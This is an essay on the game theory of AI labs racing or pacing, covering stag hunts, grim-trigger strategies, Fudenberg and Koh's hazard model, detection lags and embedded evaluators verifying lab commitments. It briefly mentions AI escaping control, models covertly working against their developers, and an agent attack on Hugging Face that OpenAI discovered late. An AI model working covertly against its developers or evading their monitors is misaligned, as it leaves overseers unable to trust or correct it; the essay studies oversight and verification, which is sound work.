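Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in a July 2026 article about the petition "Pacing the Frontier". The petition urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing down alone.

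That statement is also true of a stag hunt. In both games, a lab does worst if it holds back while its rival goes ahead. The games differ in what a lab would do if it knew its rivals had stopped, and the petition does not settle that.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that which game the labs are in depends on how dangerous the technology is. It considers two sides that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Let *q* be the chance that the AI escapes control and causes a disaster, *W* the value of winning safely, and *D* the loss from a disaster. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is less than 0 when *q* is more than *W*/(*W* + *D*), so a side that is sure its rival won't build then does better to hold back too.

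If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two people who agree that the chance of disaster is 5% could therefore disagree about whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be relative to winning. A reader of the essay objected that winning might be worth more than the essay assumes, since powerful people may hope that superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. A higher value for *W* raises the threshold and makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

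A single agent run is much less dangerous than building superintelligence, but labs also gain much less from it. Suppose a run is worth a thousandth of winning the race but could cause a disaster 9 times as bad as winning the race is good. That disaster is 9,000 times as bad as the run is good, so the threshold probability of disaster falls to about one in 9,000. A run can therefore be part of a stag hunt even if it is very unlikely to cause a disaster. For a routine coding job with no realistic path to disaster, the formula gives a prisoner's dilemma at most.

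The harm from losing to a rival does not appear in the formula, and it does not affect what a lab should do if its rival holds back. But it does affect how sure the lab needs to be that the rival will hold back. Take *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and *q* = 20%, and assume that each lab has an even chance of winning if both build. If the harm from losing is 1, a lab should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If the harm is 3, it has to be at least 62% sure. Someone who fears losing can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still consider an agreement too risky.

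The other source of disagreement is how far the labs share the risk. In the race experiment, each company bore only the risk of its own choices. Suppose instead that a single accident, with probability *p*, wipes out both companies' earnings if either of them is unsafe. A safe company with an unsafe rival then gets 5.4(1 − *p*), which is less than the 68(1 − *p*) it would get by being unsafe too. The threshold for joint safety stays at 0.515, but the upper threshold disappears. Racing remains an equilibrium however great the danger, because a company that holds back alone can still lose its earnings to an accident.

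This assumes that a second unsafe company adds no danger. If each caused accidents independently, two unsafe companies would both have to avoid an accident, and each would have an expected payoff of 68(1 − *p*)². The upper threshold would then return to 0.921. In a comment on the essay, its author makes the same point about superintelligence, saying that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, there would be a range of high risks in which each side did best to hold back whatever the other did. Ordinary agent accidents at different labs are mostly independent.

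In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how different estimates can change the game. On the view they oppose, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. Their own estimates of the risks and benefits lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for mutual racing to 1, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

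Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs only just support that conclusion. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and racing against a racer still has a higher payoff than holding back, so a player never does worse by racing than by holding back. The game would become a proper stag hunt if the danger were slightly larger or if cooperation brought some extra benefit, which they expect it to. They also warn that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a side that starts to race convinces its opponent that restraint is hopeless.

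*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that decision-makers may see falling behind as an immediate and certain loss, and catastrophe as something that might happen later. They would then give more weight to falling behind, and may see a prisoner's dilemma where the expected payoffs would make the game a stag hunt.

Models of races between states vary in the same way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether two states race or pause depends largely on how bad they think losing control of AI would be.

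Labs' public statements are weak evidence about which game they are in. Sam Altman told reporters in July that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest". A lab has reason to say this whether it would match its rivals' restraint or take advantage of it by running the experiments itself, because it gains from their restraint in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

Labs' actions are better evidence, although so far they have mostly involved small sacrifices. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait without any promise from its rivals. A lab that expected its rivals to carry on would not do this in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The wait delays research by a few days at most, so the benefits to Anthropic may have outweighed the delay, as in a harmony game. The same lab could be in a stag hunt over outside review of its riskiest runs and in a prisoner's dilemma over a year without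 any large runs.

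## When joint restraint is a stable equilibrium

Labs can rely on joint restraint only if it meets three conditions. First, no lab can gain by defecting, which means breaking the restraint while the others keep to it. Second, if a threat deters defection, the labs must be willing to carry it out if a lab defects. Third, the restraint must survive mistakes, delays in noticing a defection, and the arrival of newcomers.

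In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, restraint fails because each lab chooses only once and does better by running the experiments. Real labs face the same choice every few months, so a lab that defects has to consider how its rivals will respond the next time.

### Repeated play and the grim trigger

Suppose the two labs play that game repeatedly. In each round a lab gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it runs alone, 1 if both run, and 0 if it alone holds back. Both labs follow a grim trigger strategy, holding back until one of them runs and then running in every later round. Let δ be the value a lab puts on a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Holding back forever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Defecting is worth 4 + δ / (1 − δ), since the lab gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Holding back is at least as good if δ is one-third or more, so labs that care even moderately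 about the future can sustain restraint without a contract.

The threat also has to be credible. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's strategy is still a best response after every possible history, including those the players never expect to see. The grim trigger meets this standard here. Once both labs are running, a lab that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 1, so each would keep running. In a game of chicken, the same threat would not be credible. Each lab got −2 there if both ran, so a lab whose rival had defected and kept running would rather stop and get 0.

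Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. It is also a subgame perfect equilibrium for each lab to run its experiments in every round, whatever happened before, because neither gains by holding back alone.

Under the grim trigger, a single mistake ends restraint permanently. Suppose each lab has a 2% chance in any round of wrongly concluding that another lab has defected. Restraint then lasts about 25 rounds on average between two labs and about 10 among five. OpenAI's response to a false rumour about the Navier–Stokes problem showed that such mistakes happen. A milder strategy is to run for one round after a defection and then hold back again. A defecting lab gains 1 at once and loses 2 in the next round, so this strategy deters defection if δ is at least one-half. It requires more patience than the grim trigger, but a false alarm leads to only one bad round.

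Delays in detection make defection more tempting. If a defection goes unnoticed for one round, the defecting lab gets the payoff of 4 twice, and the grim trigger sustains restraint only if δ is at least 0.58. A newcomer that never promised restraint can also set off the trigger, even if both original labs have kept their word.

In ordinary repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for each of them than the worst the others could impose. *Catastrophe and Cooperation* (Heijnen and Dam, 2018), a study of agreements between countries that face a climate disaster, found that this is not guaranteed when a catastrophe is possible. Patient players value later rounds, but a catastrophe could prevent those rounds from happening. If every round has a 20% chance of ending the game for good, even a perfectly patient lab can give the next round only 80%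 of the weight of this one.

### A race with a shared disaster

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model the disaster as part of the game and ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits permanently. If that firm pauses, the danger remains until the threshold catches up. Pacing, in this model, means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

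| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| α | how fast a firm's profit grows from its own progress when it races | 2 |
| β | how fast a firm's profit shrinks from its rival's progress when the rival races | 1 |
| *r* | the discount rate, or how fast future profits lose value to a firm | 3 |
| *g* | the speed of safety progress, as a share of racing speed | 0.5 |
| λ | the effective hazard | 0.3, 0.7 or 1.2 |

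A firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from an equal amount of progress by its rival, so α is larger than β. The hazard may rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual race. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard is equal to it.

The rates depend on the unit of time, which is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, the example's discount rate is 30% a year, and a hazard of 0.7 is 7% a year.

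The model describes AI development in general, but it applies best to agent runs that help a lab build its next AI model. In that case, speed stands for the number and size of the runs, and the threshold stands for how much the lab's monitoring and containment can handle. The model fits a one-off demonstration poorly, because most of the danger ends when the lab switches the agents off.

### Low, middling and high danger

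Theorem 1 divides the possibilities into three ranges, and the middle range includes both of its end points. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the present positions of the two firms and the threshold, so neither firm retaliates for the other's past actions.

| Effective hazard | Pacing together forever | Racing in every situation |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | not an equilibrium | an equilibrium |
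| from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | an equilibrium | an equilibrium |
| above (1 − *g*)α | an equilibrium | not an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff arises because each firm can guarantee itself the payoff from joint racing, whatever the other does, and won't accept an agreement that offers less. If both firms are exactly at the threshold and one races, it takes the lead, so the danger depends on its progress alone and is the same as if both were racing. Its rival can't go any faster, so the firm earns at least as much as it would in a joint race. Compared with joint pacing, joint racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) but exposes them to the hazard λ, and these two effects cancel out at the lower cutoff.

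Below that cutoff, the firms are in deadlock and have nothing to negotiate about, although outsiders might badly want them to slow down.

Racing in every situation cannot be an equilibrium when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold, and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader paces, it avoids all danger until the rival catches up, but gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether it paces or races, so β does not affect the choice. When the hazard is greater than the profit growth given up, the leader gains by pacing even though its rival won't.

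When the danger is between the cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival slows down too. This range is (1 − *g*)β wide, which is the profit growth a firm gains when its rival paces instead of racing. The more the firms hurt each other by advancing, the wider the range.

### The example in numbers

With the values in the table and a constant hazard, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing together is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 times each firm's present rate of profit, which on the ten-year scale is four years' profit at today's rate. Racing together is worth 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (2 + λ) times that rate.

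The last two columns of the next table show what a firm would get if neither firm ever reacted to the other. A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing gets 1 / (1.5 + λ), and one that paces while its rival races gets 1 / (3 + λ).

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Race against a pacing rival | Pace against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
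| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm can secure 0.435 by racing, so it will not settle for 0.4. Both firms race, even though doing so creates a 26% chance of disaster in the first unit of time. A firm that counts only its own profits finds the extra growth worth the risk.

At 0.7, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma if the firms don't react to each other. A firm does best by racing while its rival paces, which gives it 0.455. But if the rival notices immediately and races too, the defecting firm gets 0.370, which is worse than pacing by only about 7%. Fudenberg and Koh also show that defection becomes profitable in this range if the rival takes long enough to notice it.

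At 1.2, joint restraint holds without any threat of a response. Racing against a rival that never responds is worth 0.370, less than the 0.4 from joint restraint, so the payoffs without reactions form a stag hunt.

The bottom row is consistent with Theorem 1, even though a firm whose rival races gets 0.313 by racing and only 0.238 by pacing. That comparison starts from a tie, where slowing down doesn't make a firm any safer because its rival creates the danger anyway. If a firm is at the threshold and ahead by 0.1 units of capability, pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.322, more than the 0.313 from racing at once. Always racing is therefore not subgame perfect, because it would require the leader to act against its own interest. At a hazard of 0.7, the same slowdown would be worth 0.354, less than the 0.370 from racing.

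The cutoffs look high given how fast labs grow. The lower one equals the extra profit growth that firms get when they all race instead of pacing. If racing made profits grow by 40% a year and pacing by 20%, the hazard would have to be at least 20% a year for selfish firms to sustain restraint. Revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster than that in the summer of 2026. The model assumes that profits grow at the same rate forever, which exaggerates the attraction of racing, but it suggests that labs will find restraint easier once their growth slows.

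### Promises, threats and taking turns

Firms that remember the past can use more elaborate strategies, such as the grim trigger in Proposition 3, where both firms pace until one deviates and then both race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, permanent pacing is possible in a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if each firm always values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing. This result holds for a much wider class of profit functions than the one in the example.

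The grim trigger is also as strong as any credible threat can be in this range. A firm can always secure the payoff from joint racing by racing itself, so no equilibrium can punish it more severely than that. At a hazard of 0.7 the threat to race forever is credible, because racing is the best response to a rival that always races. At 1.2 the threat isn't credible, because a firm with a lead would sometimes prefer to slow down, but the firms don't need it.

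The first part of Theorem 2 shows that memory may not help when danger is low. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold is a permanent joint race. This is because each firm can guarantee itself the payoff from joint racing, and every other course gives the two firms less in total. In the example, the discounting condition requires *r* + λ to be more than 5, but it is only 3.3 at a hazard of 0.3. The theorem does not rule out other arrangements there, such as taking turns, though permanent pacing is still impossible.

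The second part puts an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, and the limit holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium. It applies if the discount rate is higher than α and safety advances at more than half of racing speed. A firm can pause by itself and rely on its rival's fear of disaster to limit how far the rival goes. This guarantees the firm a minimum payoff, and an equilibrium with too much danger would give it less. The example narrowly misses the second condition because safety advances at exactly half of racing speed.

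The best arrangement for the firms is not always the safest. Proposition 2 describes cases in the middle range where both firms do better by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. Each accepts its rival's turn because its own is so profitable. This requires α > *r* + λ, which does not hold in the example. Such an agreement could look like restraint from outside because one firm is always paused, but it carries a danger that pacing would avoid.

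Under Proposition 1, faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience each make pacing easier to sustain, or at least no harder. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Firms facing a hazard of 0.3 can then sustain pacing, which they could not do before. Patience affects the cutoffs only if the hazard rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then comes late in the race.

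### Starting too late, or too far ahead

The strategies in Theorem 1 cover every situation, and even under the pacing strategy, firms race in some of them. Suppose the two firms are level but already above the threshold. To get back below it, they have to pause until safety catches up, losing growth and remaining in danger throughout. At a hazard of 0.7, they prefer this to racing only if the pause is shorter than about 0.07 units of time, or roughly eight months on the ten-year scale. At a hazard of 1.2, they would accept a pause of up to about 22 months.

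A large lead can also undermine joint restraint. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. At a hazard of 0.7, a leader at the threshold will wait if its lead is less than about 0.1 units of capability, or a year's work at full speed. With a larger lead, it does better to race forever and keep its advantage.

These figures depend on invented values, but the pattern matters for real labs. Leading labs are usually only months apart, so the size of the lead may be a smaller obstacle to restraint than the lag in safety work. If safety work is already years behind, selfish labs could prefer to continue racing, even though they would have kept an agreement that started earlier.

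The pacing equilibrium tolerates small mistakes. If one firm slips slightly ahead, its rival catches up, both wait for safety if necessary, and then they resume pacing together. Under the grim trigger, the same slip would start a permanent race.

### More than two labs

More labs means more potential defectors. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab will accept an extra month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.05 when there are two labs, 0.083 when there are three and 0.106 when there are four. A rule that set one pace for all three labs would require a reduction of only 0.0025. Each lab in this model counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and that share shrinks as the number of labs grows. Each extra lab is also another rival to win the prize from.

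Li Gan concludes that a voluntary common pace would not hold. But the labs in the paper's model choose their pace only once, so none of them has to fear retaliation as it would in a repeated game. The calculation shows how strong the temptation to defect is, and therefore how strong the threat of retaliation would have to be to deter it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, gives a more hopeful result. It assumes that stopping is permanent and that everybody sees it at once. Past a certain level of danger, the last firm still developing prefers to stop. With two firms left, each knows that if it stops, the other will follow, and the same reasoning extends to any number of firms. Restraint then doesn't depend on punishment, but it does depend on every lab being rational and knowing that the others are, and it fails if even one lab would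 never stop.

### A danger that nobody can measure

Firms in the main model know the hazard and agree about it, but real labs do neither. Suppose one lab believes the hazard is 0.7 and the other believes it is 0.3. The second lab thinks racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.4, so it defects, however worried the first lab is. An agreement between selfish labs can hold only if each believes the hazard is above the lower cutoff, so the least worried lab can prevent one.

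Uncertainty about the hazard also favours racing, even if the labs share the same doubts. Suppose a technology is equally likely to have a hazard of 0 or 1.2. If the hazard were known to be the average, 0.6, racing would be worth 0.385 and the labs could sustain pacing. Under uncertainty, racing is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.313, about 0.406, so they race. Uncertainty raises the value of racing because a racing lab gains many years of extra growth if the technology is harmless, but can lose no more than its profits if it is dangerous.

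Research that narrows the uncertainty could therefore make an agreement possible or impossible, depending on the result. The firms would pace without any threat if the research showed that the hazard was 1.2, but they would race, with no reason not to, if it showed that the hazard was 0.

### Safety progress that depends on the labs

The threshold in the model rises steadily whatever the firms do, but in practice labs carry out much of the safety research themselves, and their progress depends on staff, computing power and luck. If *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example, the cutoffs would rise to 0.8 and 1.6. Firms facing a hazard of 0.7, which could sustain pacing before, would then prefer to race. An agreement could therefore collapse because safety research had stalled, even if the danger and the labs' trust in each other had not changed.

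In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends partly on how much computing power labs devote to it. If no knowledge accumulated during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the period of danger in his calibration, so racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. A waiting period for agent runs is likewise worth little to the labs unless somebody uses the time to improve the monitoring, containment or testing of the agents.

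The labs must also agree on where the threshold is. Each lab has a reason to judge its own safeguards adequate, since a higher threshold lets it go faster. A lab could then race in good faith, or claim to, and its rivals would have to decide whether to respond.

### Harm beyond lost profits

In the model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms also counted some of the losses to society. In the example, modest concern would be enough. Suppose each firm counts an additional loss from a disaster that grows in step with its profits. At a hazard of 0.3, selfish firms race, but these firms could sustain pacing if the additional loss were at least 0.27 units of profit, or about 2.7 years' worth on the ten-year scale. Lab leaders who are sincere in what they say about catastrophe presumably count a far larger loss.

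The model's disaster is also much worse for the firms than any accident so far. Accidents that cost a lab only a small part of its earnings probably amount to an effective hazard far below the lower cutoff, and they also fell in the deadlock range of the race experiment. The threat of a race won't keep selfish labs from running experiments that risk only accidents like these. The labs would need another reason to hold back, such as penalties.

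Restraint can weaken further if the danger remains after the labs stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping normally ends the risk. But if the risk continues at the level the technology has reached, only the additional risk from going further is a reason to stop. A uniformly higher level of danger then prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. This effect applies more to models that thieves could steal or that customers already run than to an experiment that a lab can switch off.

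### A threat that endangers the lab making it

Under the grim trigger, a lab responds to a dangerous race by joining it. At a hazard of 0.7, a race that no one stops has a 50% chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time, and will eventually end that way. A firm that cares only about profit would carry out the threat, because while its rival keeps racing, falling behind costs it money and does not make it safer.

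A lab that holds back out of concern for the public would find it harder to justify answering one reckless run with many of its own. Its rivals may doubt that it would do so, and its staff might refuse. Concern for the public thus weakens the lab's threat, but it also weakens its temptation to defect. An agreement between a careful lab and a selfish one is a problem because the selfish lab is tempted to defect and the careful lab has no response that is both frightening and believable.

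Labs can choose responses that do less damage. A lab could match its rival's speed only until it catches up, as in the pacing equilibrium, or respond in another market, for example by cutting prices. It could also publish evidence of the defection, which might make the rival lose customers and recruits. A careful lab is more likely to carry out these responses because they put less at risk, but they deter defection only if the defecting lab would lose more from them than it gained.

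### Why expectations decide the outcome

In the middle range, to work out what to do, a lab has to know what its rival expects as well as the hazard, the profits and the speed of safety progress. If both labs expect pacing, pacing is the best choice for each, and if both expect a race, they race. One pair of labs could therefore pace while an otherwise identical pair races, only because their expectations differ.

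In the middle range, a statement can change the outcome without changing any payoff, though below that range talk achieves little, since each lab races whatever it hears. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. Such remarks could lead labs to expect restraint, although Amodei's doubt about enforcement makes it seem less likely.

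The stability of joint restraint also depends on whether a lab can resume after stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, when both firms are rational and each immediately sees what the other does, a permanent stop by one firm eliminates the racing equilibrium, because its rival can then stop safely. In the later model, a firm can resume at any moment, so its pause is weak evidence of what it will do next, and racing remains an equilibrium. Real pauses, including Anthropic's, have been reversible.

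*Racing to Ruin* also measures how much trust restraint requires. In the paper's model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and news of a stop arrives after a delay. With the paper's illustrative values and an average delay of two units of time, the results depend on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. If that chance is below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, an endless race becomes steadily less likely as that chance rises. At 50%, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4.4%.

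Those thresholds are low because the assumed danger is extreme, with a hazard ten times the discount rate. Labs that saw less danger would need more trust. Firms in the band between 9% and 17% are willing to stop together at a known time, but neither is willing to stop first and wait for the other to follow. Labs in that position would need to agree on a date.

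## Whether labs can check that rivals keep their word

Suppose two labs agree to end their large agent runs on the same day, but one secretly continues. Until the other finds out, the lab that broke its promise gets the best individual outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, because it runs experiments while its rival holds back. The time between a defection and its discovery by rivals is the detection lag. If the lag is long enough, a lab gains more by breaking its promise than by keeping it, even if it knows its rivals will eventually find out and retaliate.

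### The longest lag an agreement can survive

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, has a version with hidden progress. Each firm develops its AI models internally for a fixed time *L* before deploying them. Its rival sees the progress only at deployment, which is also when the progress starts to affect profit and danger. Each firm paces until it sees something from its rival that doesn't fit with pacing, then races forever.

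According to Proposition 4, whether the lag matters depends on the danger. If the danger is below the lower cutoff from the previous section, pacing is not an equilibrium, however short the lag. If the danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium, however long the lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a threshold, *L*\*. Racing together is an equilibrium at every lag.

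The example from the previous section, with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.7, shows how to find *L*\*. While its rival still paces, a defecting firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β*g* = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard reduce the value of future profit at a rate of 3 + 0.7 = 3.7, so on balance it shrinks at 2.2. Once the rival races too, profit grows at only α − β = 1, and its value shrinks at 2.7. As a multiple of the firm's initial rate of profit, defecting is therefore worth

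B(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.2*L*)) / 2.2 + e^(−2.2*L*) / 2.7

The first term is the profit before the rival responds, and the second is the profit afterwards. With no lag, defecting is worth 1 / 2.7 = 0.370, the same as a joint race. If the rival never noticed, it would be worth 1 / 2.2 = 0.455. Pacing is worth 0.4. Setting B(*L*) equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.2*L*) = 0.648, so the break-even lag *L*\* is about 0.20 units of time.

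In that time, a racing lab's own progress would multiply its profit by e^(2 × 0.197), or about 1.48. The longest tolerable lag, *L*\*, is therefore roughly the time a lab needs to raise its profit by half through its own progress. On the ten-year scale used earlier, this is two years, but it would fall to three months if growth, discounting, safety progress and danger all sped up so that a racing lab could raise its profit by half in that time.

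A defecting firm also keeps part of its gain after its rival responds. With a lag of 0.20, it is 0.1 units of capability ahead by then, and the rival cannot catch up because both are racing at full speed. The defector's profits stay about 10% higher than if the two firms had started the race with equal capability.

The same calculation for other hazards shows how quickly the limit changes:

| Hazard λ | Longest tolerable lag *L*\* | On the ten-year scale |
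|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3½ years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Labs that believe they are in great danger can tolerate slow detection of cheating. Fast detection matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

In the model, profit and danger begin at deployment, but an internal agent run can speed up research or harm outsiders on its first day. B(*L*) would be the same if profit and danger began immediately and the rival learned of the run only after a delay of *L*, because B(*L*) depends on how long the defecting firm benefits before its rival's response takes effect.

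### What outsiders can see of an agent run

Rivals and other outsiders can test a model once a lab releases it, but most evidence of an internal agent run stays inside the lab. Outsiders may see a published result, but the lab decides whether and when to publish. They may also learn that the lab is using more computing power, which suggests the size of its activity but not its purpose.

Internal logs are more informative, since they record what the agents did. But the lab controls them, and tens of thousands of agents produce far too many for people to read. Staff can explain what the logs leave out, and some move to rival labs. But they may keep quiet out of loyalty or because they own shares in the company. Rumours can also be wrong, like the one that set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

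A lab may not know what its own agents are doing, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the attack on Hugging Face showed. It could exceed a limit on agent runs without its leaders realising, so an honest statement from them would not be enough to show that the lab had complied.

Outside evaluators traditionally test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a lab's monitors cover all internal use.

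Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment period ended on 16 March and the report came out on 19 May, so a reader at a rival lab learned of the findings at least two months after the period they covered.

### If labs banned only publicised runs

A rule against publicised runs would be easy to check, because anyone could see a breach. But most runs are worthwhile even without publicity, so labs could continue them in secret, and rivals would lose their earliest evidence of these runs.

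Suppose a lab's announcements normally reveal its runs after 0.05 units of time, and secrecy increases this lag to 0.3. With the values used above, defecting from a wider agreement to pace would be worth 0.379 with the short lag and 0.411 with the long one. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the ban on publicity could cause an agreement that would otherwise hold to collapse.

A better rule would require labs to register every large run before it starts, listing its purpose, the number of agents and the planned hours. Any unregistered run would then be a breach, so an inspector who found one would not have to judge how dangerous it was. The register could be confidential, so that labs would not have to reveal their research plans to each other.

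### Evaluators inside the labs

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a lab with access like an employee's, could shorten or eliminate the lag. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls embedding such evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

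Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Its first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the METR team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

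Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that examines models' inner workings).

| Evaluator | Lab | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices |
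| Accenture | Anthropic | models' capabilities, alignment and safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | what happens inside models during training |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators' own descriptions support this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's six weeks of access, starting in early December, are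 not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can refuse any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

An evaluator inside one lab mainly reassures that lab's rivals. METR's work at Anthropic could help OpenAI find out quickly if Anthropic defects, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from it. Between the model's cutoffs, restraint holds only if each firm's defection is detected within *L*\*. A lab that can hide a run for longer than that has an incentive to defect, however open the other lab is.

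### Measuring a lab's pace

Most of these evaluators look for dangerous behaviour rather than check whether a lab has slowed down. METR has come closest to measuring a lab's pace. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal figures for benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

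METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing is twice as fast as pacing. An evaluator as uncertain as METR was after eleven weeks inside the lab could easily mistake one for the other.

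An agreement would be easier to check if it set limits on something an evaluator can count, such as agent-hours or the days a lab waits between finishing a model and using it for research. These measures are less closely related to danger than capability is, and labs would look for ways around the limits. But an evaluator could tell within days whether a lab had kept to them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support. Companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could show to be true or false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and publish what they find. A claim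 such as "no agent worked for more than 24 hours last month without a registered plan" is specific enough to test this way, unlike "our agents are safe". Cotra's objection therefore applies more to promises to stay safe than to promises to do less.

### What evaluators may tell the world

The terms on which an evaluator can publish matter as much as its access to the lab. If it learns on the first day that the lab has broken the agreement but cannot tell anyone outside the lab, rivals find out no sooner than they would without an evaluator.

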